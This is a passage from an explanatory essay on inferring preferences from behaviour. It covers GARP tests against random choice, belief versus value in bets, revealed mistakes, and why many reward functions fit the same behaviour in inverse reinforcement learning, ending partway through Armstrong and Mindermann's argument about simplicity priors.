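Passing a GARP test means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. In 1987 Bronars turned this model into a benchmark by calculating how often such consumers would violate GARP if they faced the same budgets as the real ones. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's model as the alternative to rational choice.

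On the budgets that Ann and Ben faced, a shopper violates GARP by choosing, on both trips, a basket that would have cost less on the other trip. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ bags of each good, and such baskets make up a third of each line. A random shopper therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. Since a random shopper would pass eight times in nine, Ben's pass hardly distinguishes him from one.

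Experimenters can make the test much better at detecting random choice by offering more budgets. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applies Bronars' method to an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. Random choosers would have violated GARP 75% of the time, while only 9% of the participants did. In another experiment, where people traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, random choosers would have violated GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of the participants did.

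Crawford and De Rock describe a score that Selten proposed in 1991 to combine such figures. It is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. The score is 91 − 25 = 66 percentage points for the sharing experiment and 56 − 9 = 47 for the gambles. In a test with only Ben's two budgets, it could not exceed 11 points even if every shopper passed.

The budgets also have to cross, preferably near the baskets people choose. If one budget allows everything another does and more, no pair of choices from them can violate GARP. Annual spending records come close to this because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. An app's order history may have the same weakness if its customers see much the same menu and prices every week.

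Andreoni and colleagues suggest a more realistic benchmark than random choice. They combine one participant's choice from one budget with another participant's choice from the next, and count how many of these composite people violate GARP. In their illustration, about 12% of the random choosers in Bronars' method violate GARP with a particular pair of budgets. With the same budgets, 25% of the composites violate it if the participants chose near the point where the budget lines cross, and none do if the participants all chose far from it.

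In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper whose ten purchases pass a test of rationality to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that enough purchases at randomly varied prices will reveal a departure from rationality of any given size with high probability. The proof requires that small changes in price never cause large jumps in what people buy, and that the analyst knows a limit on how large the jumps can be. That limit may be hard to determine, so they offer the result as a foundation for later methods rather than a ready procedure. *Are consumers rational?* proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that analysts presume behaviour is random until the data reject that presumption.

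Even a demanding test measures only how consistent people's choices are. In one experiment that Andreoni and colleagues review, very drunk people still chose fairly consistently, which is a reason not to treat passing such a test as evidence of considered preferences.

Average behaviour can be consistent even when individual behaviour is not. Peck (2006) shows this with Becker's random consumers. If every division of the budget between two goods is equally likely, these consumers spend half their money on each good on average. With £10 and Ann's prices, they buy an average of 5 bags of crisps and 2.5 of apples when crisps are cheap, and the reverse when apples are cheap. A single person with a standard textbook utility function would buy these same baskets, although none of the random consumers has any preferences. A company that fits a model to the average behaviour of its users could easily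 infer a preference that none of them has.

### Why a bet does not separate belief from value

Ann and Ben know what is in the bags they buy, but when people are unsure what they will get, their choices depend on what they expect as well as on what they want. This dependence on expectations was one of the philosophical objections to equating preferences with choices, and a simple bet shows how it affects measurement.

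Suppose someone would rather have £10 if it rains tomorrow than £15 if it stays dry. If a pound is worth the same to them in any weather, and £15 is worth one and a half times as much to them as £10, then they must put the chance of rain, p, above 0.6, because 10p > 15(1 − p).

But perhaps they sell ice cream. Rain ruins their income, so they need money more on a wet day. They might put the chance of rain at only 0.5 and make the same choice, provided that a pound in the rain is worth more than 1.5 times as much to them as a pound in the dry. If v is the value of a rainy-day pound relative to a dry-day pound, the choice tells us only that

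p / (1 − p) × v > 1.5

Many pairs of belief and value satisfy this:

| Chance the person gives to rain | Value of a pound in the rain, compared with a pound in the dry |
|---|---|
| 30% | more than 3.5 times as much |
| 50% | more than 1.5 times as much |
| 60% | more than the same |
| 75% | more than half as much |

Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. More bets on the weather do not solve it. By varying the sums, we could find exactly where the person switches from one bet to the other, but that would give us only the product of the odds and the relative value of money in the rain. If we double that value and halve the odds of rain, the prediction for every bet stays the same, so the two explanations are *observationally equivalent*.

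The pantry example has the same ambiguity. An owner who buys extra crisps on Fridays may expect guests, or may think guests unlikely but dread having nothing to offer them. In either case the owner would stop buying the extra crisps on learning that nobody was coming, but before finding out, the two kinds of owner would pay very different amounts for news of the guests' plans.

If the owner knows that guests come on only one Friday in ten, reliable news of whether they are coming would save the cost of the extra crisps nine weeks out of ten. An owner who feels sure of guests expects the news to save nothing. This comparison separates belief from value by assuming that a pound is worth the same to the owner whether or not guests come.

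### Recovering a preference from a mistake

Even when we know what someone believes, their choice may not show what they want. Berneman (2016) points out in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that an investor can want the highest return, know which fund offers it, and buy a different one by accident.

The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin nevertheless think behaviour can reveal preferences which people fail to act on, as long as their mistakes are systematic. Their paper *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) proposes a method with three steps, each needing its own assumption.

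1. Find out what the person believes by offering bets. This assumes that the person wants a better chance of winning money, and that money is worth the same to them whichever way the bet turns out.
2. Compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. This assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities, which is easy for a fair coin and hard for the stock market.
3. Write a theory of the person's preferences and mistakes that explains these bets and as much other behaviour as possible. This assumes a particular kind of mistake, and often also that in some circumstances the person makes no mistake.

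Köszegi and Rabin illustrate the method with an imaginary person who bets on a fair coin. Before each flip, the person names a cutoff q between 0 and 1, and the observer then draws a random number r from the same range. If r is below q, tails gives the person a probability 1 − r of winning $1. Otherwise, heads gives the person a probability r of winning $1.

This procedure makes honesty the best strategy. If someone thinks the chance of tails is p, their overall probability of winning is p(1 − r) with the bet on tails and (1 − p)r with the bet on heads. The bet on tails is better exactly when r is less than p, so the person does best by naming p as the cutoff.

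Suppose the person names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails in a row. The true chance of tails is 0.5 every time. The obvious explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". State-dependent utility could explain the same bets, but only if a dollar is worth 22% more to the person when the next flip breaks a run of six than when it extends the run, and the same on heads or tails when there have been no flips. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky". The bets are consistent with both explanations, so the case for the gambler's fallacy is that it is simpler and also explains behaviour elsewhere.

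Once we know that a person commits the gambler's fallacy, we can use that mistake to learn what they like. Suppose that after a coin lands heads six times, the person would rather get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the reverse. After six tails they prefer the reverse, and with no earlier flips they don't mind. If we assume that the person knows the coin is fair, these preferences make no sense, since both arrangements give an even chance of each berry. If we assume the gambler's fallacy, the person is attaching blueberries to the side they think is more likely, so they must like blueberries more. Someone with correct beliefs would have been indifferent between the arrangements, and we would have learned nothing about their taste in berries.

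The same reasoning can recover how much someone values different sums of money. In an example from Köszegi and Rabin, Giles and Fiona both value money by its square root, but only Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. After six heads, she thinks the next flip has a 0.45 chance of heads and a 0.55 chance of tails. She would therefore choose a bet that pays $9 for heads and $11 for tails over one that pays $11 for heads and $9.10 for tails, although her choice pays five cents less on average. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would think that she sometimes prefers less money to more. Her choices fit the same square-root rule as Giles's when the observer uses the probabilities she believes.

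People can also bet on their own behaviour. The person picks one future option, and the observer pays them a small amount only if they take it when the time comes. If someone always bets on exercising, always watches television instead, and would commit to exercise if they could, they are overestimating their self-control. The pantry's maker could let the owner bet on whether a large bag of crisps will last the week.

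The payment must be too small to change what the person does, and even then the result can be ambiguous. Someone who watches television 75% of the time but bets that they will exercise may know they will probably lose, and want the bet as an extra reason to exercise. Köszegi and Rabin admit that they have not found a way to measure beliefs in these cases.

Hunger raises a similar difficulty because it changes how much food is worth to people. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a diner who bets on what they will order later. The diner bets on a main course if hungry now and an appetiser if full now, but their eventual order depends only on how hungry they are at the time. This mistake of underestimating how much one's wants will change is called *projection bias*. An observer therefore can't use the diner's forecasts to decide whether a main course when fairly full is worth more to them than an appetiser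 when hungry. Köszegi and Rabin suggest asking what the diner would pay for each dish at the time, in something whose value doesn't depend on hunger, such as retirement savings. The observer can then compare wants across states, but only if the value of savings stays fixed and hungry people correctly judge what food is worth to them while hungry.

The third step of the method is the least secure. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who, before labour, predicts and would choose a birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is best for her if projection bias kept her from imagining the pain, but her earlier plan is the better guide if she had a problem of self-control. An observer can therefore be certain that her prediction was wrong and still not know which choice to respect. Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists can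 look for other behaviour on which the two theories disagree, as they do with any pair of rival theories. That is reasonable when there are two known candidates, but it helps less when the form of the mistake is wholly unknown.

The first step can fail too. An investor who already owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, and will probably value money more then, just as the ice-cream seller does in the rain. The investor's bets on the market therefore reflect this need for money as well as their forecast. The coin example avoids the problem because nobody's livelihood depends on the next flip. But people usually have a stake in the events that matter to them, and an order history seldom contains bets that would separate the effect of that stake from the effect of their beliefs.

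### When somebody else makes the choice

Köszegi and Rabin argue that assuming people make no mistakes would not be enough to work out what is best for someone when another party chooses for them. Defenders of the traditional approach might prefer that assumption because it would let them avoid all these others.

Their example is deliberately extreme. Suppose a person is fully rational, but how much they like an outcome depends on what else they could have chosen. Write u(cake | cake, death) for the utility of getting cake when a painful death was also available, and u(cake | cake) for the utility of getting cake when it was the only possibility. The person's preferences are:

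u(cake | cake, death) > u(death | cake, death)

u(death | death) > u(cake | cake)

Suppose a person picks cake over death every time they have the choice, but would be happier if somebody imposed death on them than if somebody imposed cake. We could watch them choose cake a million times without learning which imposed outcome would make them happier, because they do not choose in those situations.

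If we ask the person to choose between a future where they can have only cake and one where they can have only death, they can still end up with either. Both outcomes are therefore available, so the first line applies again and they will pick the future with cake. Every experiment that offers a choice changes the situation in the same way, so unlimited choice data cannot rule out the second line.

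Nobody believes that people have such preferences about death. We reject the idea because we assume that having to choose does not reverse how someone ranks the outcomes, and that assumption comes from outside the choice data. Köszegi and Rabin think the assumption is often reasonable, but they cite psychological evidence that it often fails. The polite dinner guest who leaves the biggest apple for others might be delighted if the host put it on their plate. The pantry's owner might never order an expensive cheese but enjoy finding one in the kitchen, or might happily choose crisps in a shop but resent a machine that supplied them. Because the pantry chooses food for its owner, its maker needs to know how the owner feels about food they didn't choose themselves, and can't tell that from records of the owner's own choices alone.

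## Finding how many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Afriat's theorem treats every shopping trip as a separate choice, but many choices, such as taking a job or moving to another city, change what a person can do next. An observer who sees only the actions has to work out whether the person acted for the immediate result or for what came later. This is harder still when people's mistakes take an unknown form. But even if a person knows what every action leads to and chooses well apart from random noise, as the softmax formula describes, infinitely many reward functions will fit everything that person does.

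### The reward function that fits everything

In the basic version of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows which situations a person can be in, what the person can do in each, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and how strongly the person discounts the future. The observer also knows the person's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, and tries to find the reward function the person is pursuing.

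Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out this problem in 2000, first assumed that the person always takes a best action. They proved that a reward function fits such behaviour exactly when, in every situation, the action taken is at least as good under that function as every alternative, counting later consequences. A constant reward meets this condition because it makes all actions tie, so it fits anything a person does, just as a constant utility function fits any list of purchases.

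Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that new tasks can remove from the ambiguity that no experiment can. Their example of the second kind is a person whose rewards in four situations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the person's best actions stay the same in every possible environment. The subtraction removes only a reward the person would have received whatever they did, and the division only changes the unit. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial because both lists describe the same incentives. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is the same in every situation, since a person who cares about nothing might do anything. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only for people who care about something.

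The other kind of ambiguity arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the situations we have observed but different behaviour in others. If a mouse always runs to a corner that holds both cheese and a warm nest, we cannot tell which it is after, but we can move the nest and see where the mouse goes. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. An experimenter who must pick from a fixed list of environments can do nearly as well as possible by picking the most informative one each time.

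Noise in people's choices gives the observer some extra information about their rewards. If crisps and apples had equal rewards and led to the same future, the softmax formula would predict that the pantry's owner takes each half the time, so an owner who takes crisps on 73% of evenings cannot have a constant reward. The frequencies also show how much better one option is than another. If the observer knows α, the number that sets how reliably the person picks the better option, the frequencies also determine the scale of the rewards. The observer needs α for this because doubling it and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. The calculations below set α to 1.

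### Turning any behaviour model into a reward function

To apply the softmax formula to behaviour over time, we need a value for each situation as well as for each action. Write r(s,a) for the reward of action a in situation s, β for the discount factor, and E[V(s')] for the average value of the situation s' that comes next. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

The second line has a natural meaning if the noise comes from considerations that the observer cannot see. V(s) is then the average value of whichever option turns out best on the day, measured so that the unseen considerations average zero. Two options worth 0 each have a joint value of log 2, or 0.69, because the person can take whichever suits them at the time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists who assume unseen considerations and machine-learning researchers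 who assume deliberately varied behaviour arrive at these same two equations. The softmax formula now has a short form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Now take any behaviour model that gives every available action some chance, however small, and define the reward of each action as the logarithm of its predicted probability:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

Suppose every situation has a value of 0. Then Q(s,a) is log π(a|s), and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is log 1, or 0. This matches the assumption, and the equations have only one solution, so every value is indeed 0. The softmax formula then gives each action a probability of exp(log π(a|s)), which is π(a|s), so the reward function reproduces the behaviour model exactly.

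For the owner who takes crisps on 73% of evenings and an apple on 27%, this gives crisps a reward of −0.315 and an apple a reward of −1.309. The difference is about one unit, as before. The derivation doesn't require the behaviour to be sensible. It works for somebody who chooses by the phase of the moon, and for Centaur, the language model trained on choices from psychological experiments. Anyone could take the logarithms of Centaur's probabilities and call them a reward function. This function would fit the choices exactly as well as Centaur does and contain no further information about what the participants wanted.

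If the only other requirement is softmax choice, a perfect fit therefore doesn't support the claim that a reward function describes what people want, because any model of behaviour can pass that test once we relabel it as a reward function.

By the formula above, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which Kang calls the soft advantage. It is the value of an action compared with the value of the situation. An action can have a high advantage because it is pleasant now or because it leads somewhere good, and we can't tell which from the advantage alone. Treating the advantage as the reward gives every later situation a value of 0, which amounts to assuming that only the present matters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption and so treat the person as short-sighted.

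### The whole family of reward functions

The log-policy reward is one of infinitely many that fit. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward function to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s)

When an action takes the person to a new situation, the reward for that action includes an extra amount equal to the new situation's h, discounted by one step. The same h is then subtracted from the reward for their next action, which cancels the extra amount once discounting is applied. Since the subtraction is the same whatever they do next, it cannot affect their choice.

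We can check this by guessing that the change lowers the value of every situation by h, so that V'(s) = V(s) − h(s). The new value of an action is then

Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s) + β E[V(s') − h(s')] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The two terms containing h(s') cancel. Every action in situation s loses h(s), so the value of the situation falls by h(s) too, as we guessed. The difference between Q and V stays the same, and so does every probability.

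Ng, Harada and Russell described such changes in 1999 under the name *reward shaping*. They wanted to give learning machines hints along the way without changing which behaviour was best. Because the best behaviour stays the same, an observer who sees only that behaviour can't infer which of the reward functions produced it.

It also turns out that the family contains every reward function that fits. If r fits, then log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')] − V(s), and rearranging gives

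r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − β E[V(s')] + V(s)

This is the log-policy reward, shaped with h equal to −V. Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen and any values assigned to the situations, exactly one reward function produces both. If we know the values, the observed behaviour determines the reward function, but we can't learn the values directly from the behaviour.

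Economists had run into the same problem in models of choice over time, which Rawat and Rust compare with inverse reinforcement learning. Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to situations and actions that vary continuously, and also notes that rewards for things the person never does can take any value.

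With 10 situations and 5 actions in each, there are 50 rewards to find. The policy gives only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each situation. A million situations would leave a million unknowns, and watching the person for longer would not reduce that number.

Cao and colleagues simulated this case with randomly generated rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. They started their program from six random points and gave it the exact policy and the exact consequences of every action, so a lack of data could not explain a failure to find the true reward function. The reward functions it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true one.

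One response is to use a rule to choose one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, then study how accurately it can be estimated from data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a reward function chosen by least squares, and proves guarantees for finite amounts of data. These guarantees are useful to anyone who needs a stable estimate, but they apply only to the reward function the rule selects, and a different one may describe what the person actually wants.

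### Three explanations of retirement

A small example shows how reward functions in the same family can differ. Suppose a group of workers all want the same things. Each year, 80% of those still working retire and the other 20% stay another year. Retirement is permanent, and the discount factor is 0.9 per year. The log-policy reward is log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 for staying at work, log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for the year of retiring, and log 1 = 0 for each year after that. Setting h to 10 or −10 for retirement, while leaving it at 0 for work, gives two more reward functions.

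| h for retirement | Reward for another year at work | Reward for the year of retiring | Reward for each later year | Predicted chance of retiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | −1.609 | 8.777 | −1 | 80% |
| −10 | −1.609 | −9.223 | 1 | 80% |

In the second row, a reward of −1 every year for ever adds up to −10 after discounting. Discounted by one more year, that becomes −9, and 8.777 − 9 = −0.223, as in the first row. The third row works the same way with the signs reversed.

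The workers in these rows want very different things. In the second row, they love the farewell party, and the years that follow are only slightly better than work. In the third, they dread leaving, but retirement is far better than work. If we set h to 30, the year of retiring has a reward of 26.777 and each later year has a reward of −3, which is worse than a year at work. So we can't even conclude from four workers in five retiring every year that they would rather be retired than working.

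Now suppose the employer is short of staff and calls retirees back to work as soon as the farewell party ends. Both actions then have the same consequences, so only the difference between their immediate rewards matters. That difference is 1.386 in the first row, 10.386 in the second and −7.614 in the third. The predicted chance of retiring each year is therefore 80% in the first row, 99.997% in the second, where workers love the party, and 0.05% in the third, where they dread it.

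### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour under three common assumptions about the person. Two of these are forms of softmax choice. In one, people value the future as if they will always choose the best action from then on, while in the other, the value they place on the future also depends on the variability of their own choices, as in the equations above. Under either form, the reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ only by reward shaping and one other kind of change.

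The extra change appears when a reward can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, and buying it is worth 1 unit on average. Winning might be worth 10 and losing 0. Winning and losing might both be worth 1, because the person enjoys the draw. Or winning might be worth 0 and losing 1.11, if the person prefers to lose. All three average 1, so they lead to the same purchases. If the chance of winning rose to one in two, the averages would be 5, 1 and 0.56.

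The third assumption is that the person always takes a best action. More reward functions fit the same behaviour under this assumption, since any change to the rewards is allowed as long as the best actions stay best. If a commuter takes the train every day, we learn that the train comes first, but not whether the bus or the car comes second. If their choices were somewhat noisy, they would occasionally take the bus or the car, and how often they took each would show the order.

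For both kinds of softmax choice, Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity does no harm as long as we use the reward function in the environment where we learned it. Every member of the family then ranks all possible policies in the same order. This is because the loan's advances and repayments cancel over time whatever the workers do, leaving only a fixed amount that depends on where they started. An adviser judging plans for retirement would recommend the same plan whichever row of the table they used, as long as retirement stayed permanent.

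That guarantee does not hold in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of consequences, or one discount factor, may give the wrong best actions under another. They also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong one loses little reward. After any change in the environment, even a different outcome for one action in one situation, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

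The retirement example shows where this result comes from. Suppose the employer calls back only 1% of those who retire. Changing h from 10 to −10 lowers the predicted chance of retiring only from 80.2% to 79.8%. But h can be any number. At 10,000 the prediction is 99.998%, and at −10,000 it is practically zero, because 1% of an enormous number is still large. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible rewards, including implausible ones such as a farewell party worth 9,000 units. An analyst who can defend a limit on the size of rewards may trust predictions about small changes. The analyst needs a basis for that limit other than the workers' behaviour, because enormous rewards fit that behaviour just as well.

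This limits what economists most want to do with a reward function, which is to predict the effects of untried policies. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions do. Such predictions may therefore require people's actual reward function, and another that fits the same behaviour is often not enough.

### Assuming one reward in every situation

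Economists usually narrow the family of reward functions by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each situation. Kang calls this action an *anchor action* and gives the example of John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines. The anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst sets its reward using the cost of a new engine instead of inferring it.

The rest follows in three steps. Comparing the probability of each action with that of the anchor gives the differences between the values of actions. The known reward of the anchor then gives an equation for the value of each situation:

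V(s) = r(s,anchor) + β E[V(s') after the anchor] − log π(anchor|s)

These equations contain no unknown rewards and have exactly one solution. Once we know every value, we can find each action's immediate reward by subtracting the value of the future from the value of the action.

Suppose we know that another year at work has a reward of −1.609 and that a year in retirement has a reward of 0. Then both situations have a value of 0, and the year of retiring must have a reward of −0.223. If we had assumed that a year in retirement has a reward of 1, the value of being retired would have been 10, and the same steps would have given the year of retiring a reward of −9.223. Each unit we add to the assumed reward of retirement lowers our estimate for the year of retiring by 9. We cannot tell from the workers' behaviour which assumption is right, because both fit it perfectly.

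Kang describes the anchor as "a normalization, not a restriction", since it does not limit which patterns of behaviour the model can represent. That is correct, but calling it a normalization understates how much it assumes. Choosing a zero point for the whole reward function doesn't change the predicted behaviour in any environment. An anchor fixes a separate number for every situation, and a wrong number leads to wrong predictions when the consequences of actions change, as it would for the employer who calls people back. A bus company can get the number from its engine invoices, but few people could say how much an evening without crisps is worth to them.

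### Watching the same wants under different conditions

We can avoid assuming rewards if we can observe people who want the same things but weigh the future differently. Suppose a second group of workers has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. The three rows of the table predict the same behaviour for the first group, but they predict that 80%, 99.6% or 0.7% of the second group will retire each year, so the second group's retirement rate would show which row is right.

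Cao and colleagues tested this in their computer experiment by adding a second policy, for a person with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25. From the same six starting points, the program recovered the true rewards each time, apart from a constant added to all of them. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

Observing behaviour under two discount factors identifies the reward function only if people's actions also lead to sufficiently different situations. Suppose we can give each situation a number, not all the same, so that in any given situation all the available actions lead to the same number on average. Those numbers are then a part of the reward function that a change in discounting will not reveal. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states this as a condition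 that a computer can check.

Changing the consequences of actions can rule out reward functions, as changing the discount factor can. For example, if the share of workers who retire fell from 80% to 0.05% after the employer decided to call back retirees, only the third row would still fit. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward function, apart from an added constant, whenever they differ in the right way. Roughly, this means that no two sets of values for the situations may explain the same rewards in both environments, unless one of the sets gives every situation the same value.

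Cao and colleagues did not check whether their own experiment met this condition, which is hard to verify in the form they gave. Rolland and colleagues turned it into an equivalent test on a table of numbers built from the discount factors and the consequences of each action. They applied the test to 100 randomly generated problems, each with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all of them passed. They also point out that one person is enough, instead of two, if that person's environment changes over time while their wants stay the same, as is often the case in economic data.

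All these methods require the analyst to assume that the reward function stays the same while everything else changes. That is hard to defend for two different people, since patient and impatient workers may well differ in how much they enjoy a party. It can also fail for one person. Köszegi and Rabin's imaginary person, whose liking for an outcome depends on what else was available, has no fixed reward function across two environments with different options. The analyst must also know both discount factors and the consequences of every action, and the people must have correct beliefs about those consequences. If the workers did not know that the employer would call them back, we would learn nothing new from their behaviour in the second environment.

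The environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the consequences of actions from data, and a small error in those estimates can make two environments pass the test when they should fail. Rolland and colleagues calculate by what margin the estimated environments must pass before we can trust the result.

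### What no number of people can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that watching any number of people in any number of environments will not identify the reward function if each environment includes something that changes entirely by itself, such as the weather or the stock market.

Adding 5 units to the reward of every action on sunny days would give nobody a reason to act differently, because nobody can make the sun shine. A person's choices may show that they prefer the beach to the cinema when it is sunny, but they cannot show whether the person is happier on sunny days than on wet ones. This does not matter for predicting trips to the beach, but it would matter a good deal for judging how well the person's year had gone or recommending a country to live in.

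Rolland and colleagues tested this on simulated travellers crossing a grid where the wind blows from a random direction. Observing up to four travellers, each under different winds, narrowed the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, but adding more travellers did not narrow it further. The remaining set still did not identify the true reward function, although the functions in it correctly predicted behaviour under new winds. A model can therefore predict what a person will do after some changes in the environment without identifying what the person wants.

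### Limiting what a reward can depend on

The remaining remedy is to assume that the reward function has a simple form. In a standard model of how a firm invests, Rolland and colleagues found that they could not identify the rewards from two environments, because the firm's productivity changes by itself. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, its existing capital and its new investment. With only three weights to find, they recovered the reward function exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores the related assumptions that rewards combine a small number of features, or that rewards which can vary over time change only rarely. Accounting supplies a list of what matters to a firm in such a model, but no comparable list exists for a person, and if something were left out, the weights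 on the other items would have to make up for it.

A more common assumption is that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. For the workers, this means that the year of retiring has the same reward as any other year at work. Only one reward function then fits, apart from an added constant, and it makes a year in retirement worth 1.76 units more than a year at work. The conclusion that the farewell is neither pleasant nor unpleasant comes from the assumption rather than the data, because the assumption rules out everyone in the second and third rows of the table.

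Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method that Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a computer's imitation, and uses the classifier's output to build a reward function. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and the outcomes of actions are certain, the classifier supplies log π(a|s), the log-probability of action a in situation s, which any good behaviour model already contains. This can be split into a reward and a value for the future only if rewards depend on the situation alone and people's actions connect the situations closely enough. If outcomes are uncertain, the method needs still stronger assumptions.

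Some researchers have stopped looking for the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies players who respond to one another, aims only for a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one. This goal is sensible for predicting the players' moves, but a reward function that meets it is still a model of behaviour, and the players may want something quite different.

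## Allowing for mistakes of unknown kind

The softmax formula allows only for random mistakes. Someone who resolves every morning to eat fewer crisps and finishes the bag every evening errs in the same direction each time. Psychologists have described many biases of this sort, but nobody has a complete list to build into a model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer who assumes nothing about a person's mistakes cannot learn from behaviour both what the person wants and how they go wrong. This is because any behaviour is compatible with any wants, given a suitable account of the mistakes.

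### Three explanations that always fit

Their proof assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. The observer must split this policy into a reward function and a planner. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly that policy.

Suppose that in the shop, the pantry's owner always buys a small bag of crisps instead of a large one, and in the kitchen, they always eat crisps instead of an apple. Three pairs fit this policy, and we can construct the same three for any other policy.

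| Planner | Rewards in the shop | Rewards in the kitchen | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does these two things whatever the rewards are | small bag 0, large bag 0 | crisps 0, apple 0 | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | small bag 1, large bag 0 | crisps 1, apple 0 | To do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | small bag −1, large bag 0 | crisps −1, apple 0 | To do anything else |

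A pantry could bring the first owner anything. It should keep supplying the second with small bags of crisps and offer the third large bags and apples.

The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it is also compatible with every other reward function. For example, the owner might have a passion for mangoes that never affects anything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without a further premise.

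Watching the owner in more environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the owner would do in every environment, and all three pairs reproduce that behavior. More environments can help when the observer knows the planner. For example, an observer who knew that workers chose by the softmax formula could learn more about their wants by seeing what they did when their employer called retirees back.

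### The cost of acting on the wrong explanation

An assistant that does not know which pair is right might look for a cautious course of action that does reasonably well under all of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that this approach has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result. An assistant's *regret* is the reward it could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any behaviour and any reward function.

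Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the pantry must order either crisps or apples. The largest possible regret is 2, when it orders something worth −1 and the alternative was worth 1. A pantry that always orders crisps can have a regret of 2. If it tosses a fair coin, its average regret is 1 whether the owner loves crisps and hates apples or the reverse, and no other rule has a lower average regret in the worst case.

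This worst case includes owners who hate everything they choose. The bound is alarming only if we have no grounds for ruling out such owners, so we need to ask what those grounds could be.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. The three pairs in the table look contrived, so one might expect this rule to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove two results and conjecture a third.

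The first result is that the three contrived pairs are all close to the minimum complexity. Adding one short instruction, to give the reward function to the planner, turns the shortest program that produces a fitting pair into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three contrived pairs. For the indifferent planner, for example, those lines would amount to "ignore the rewards and follow this policy". The shortest program for each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

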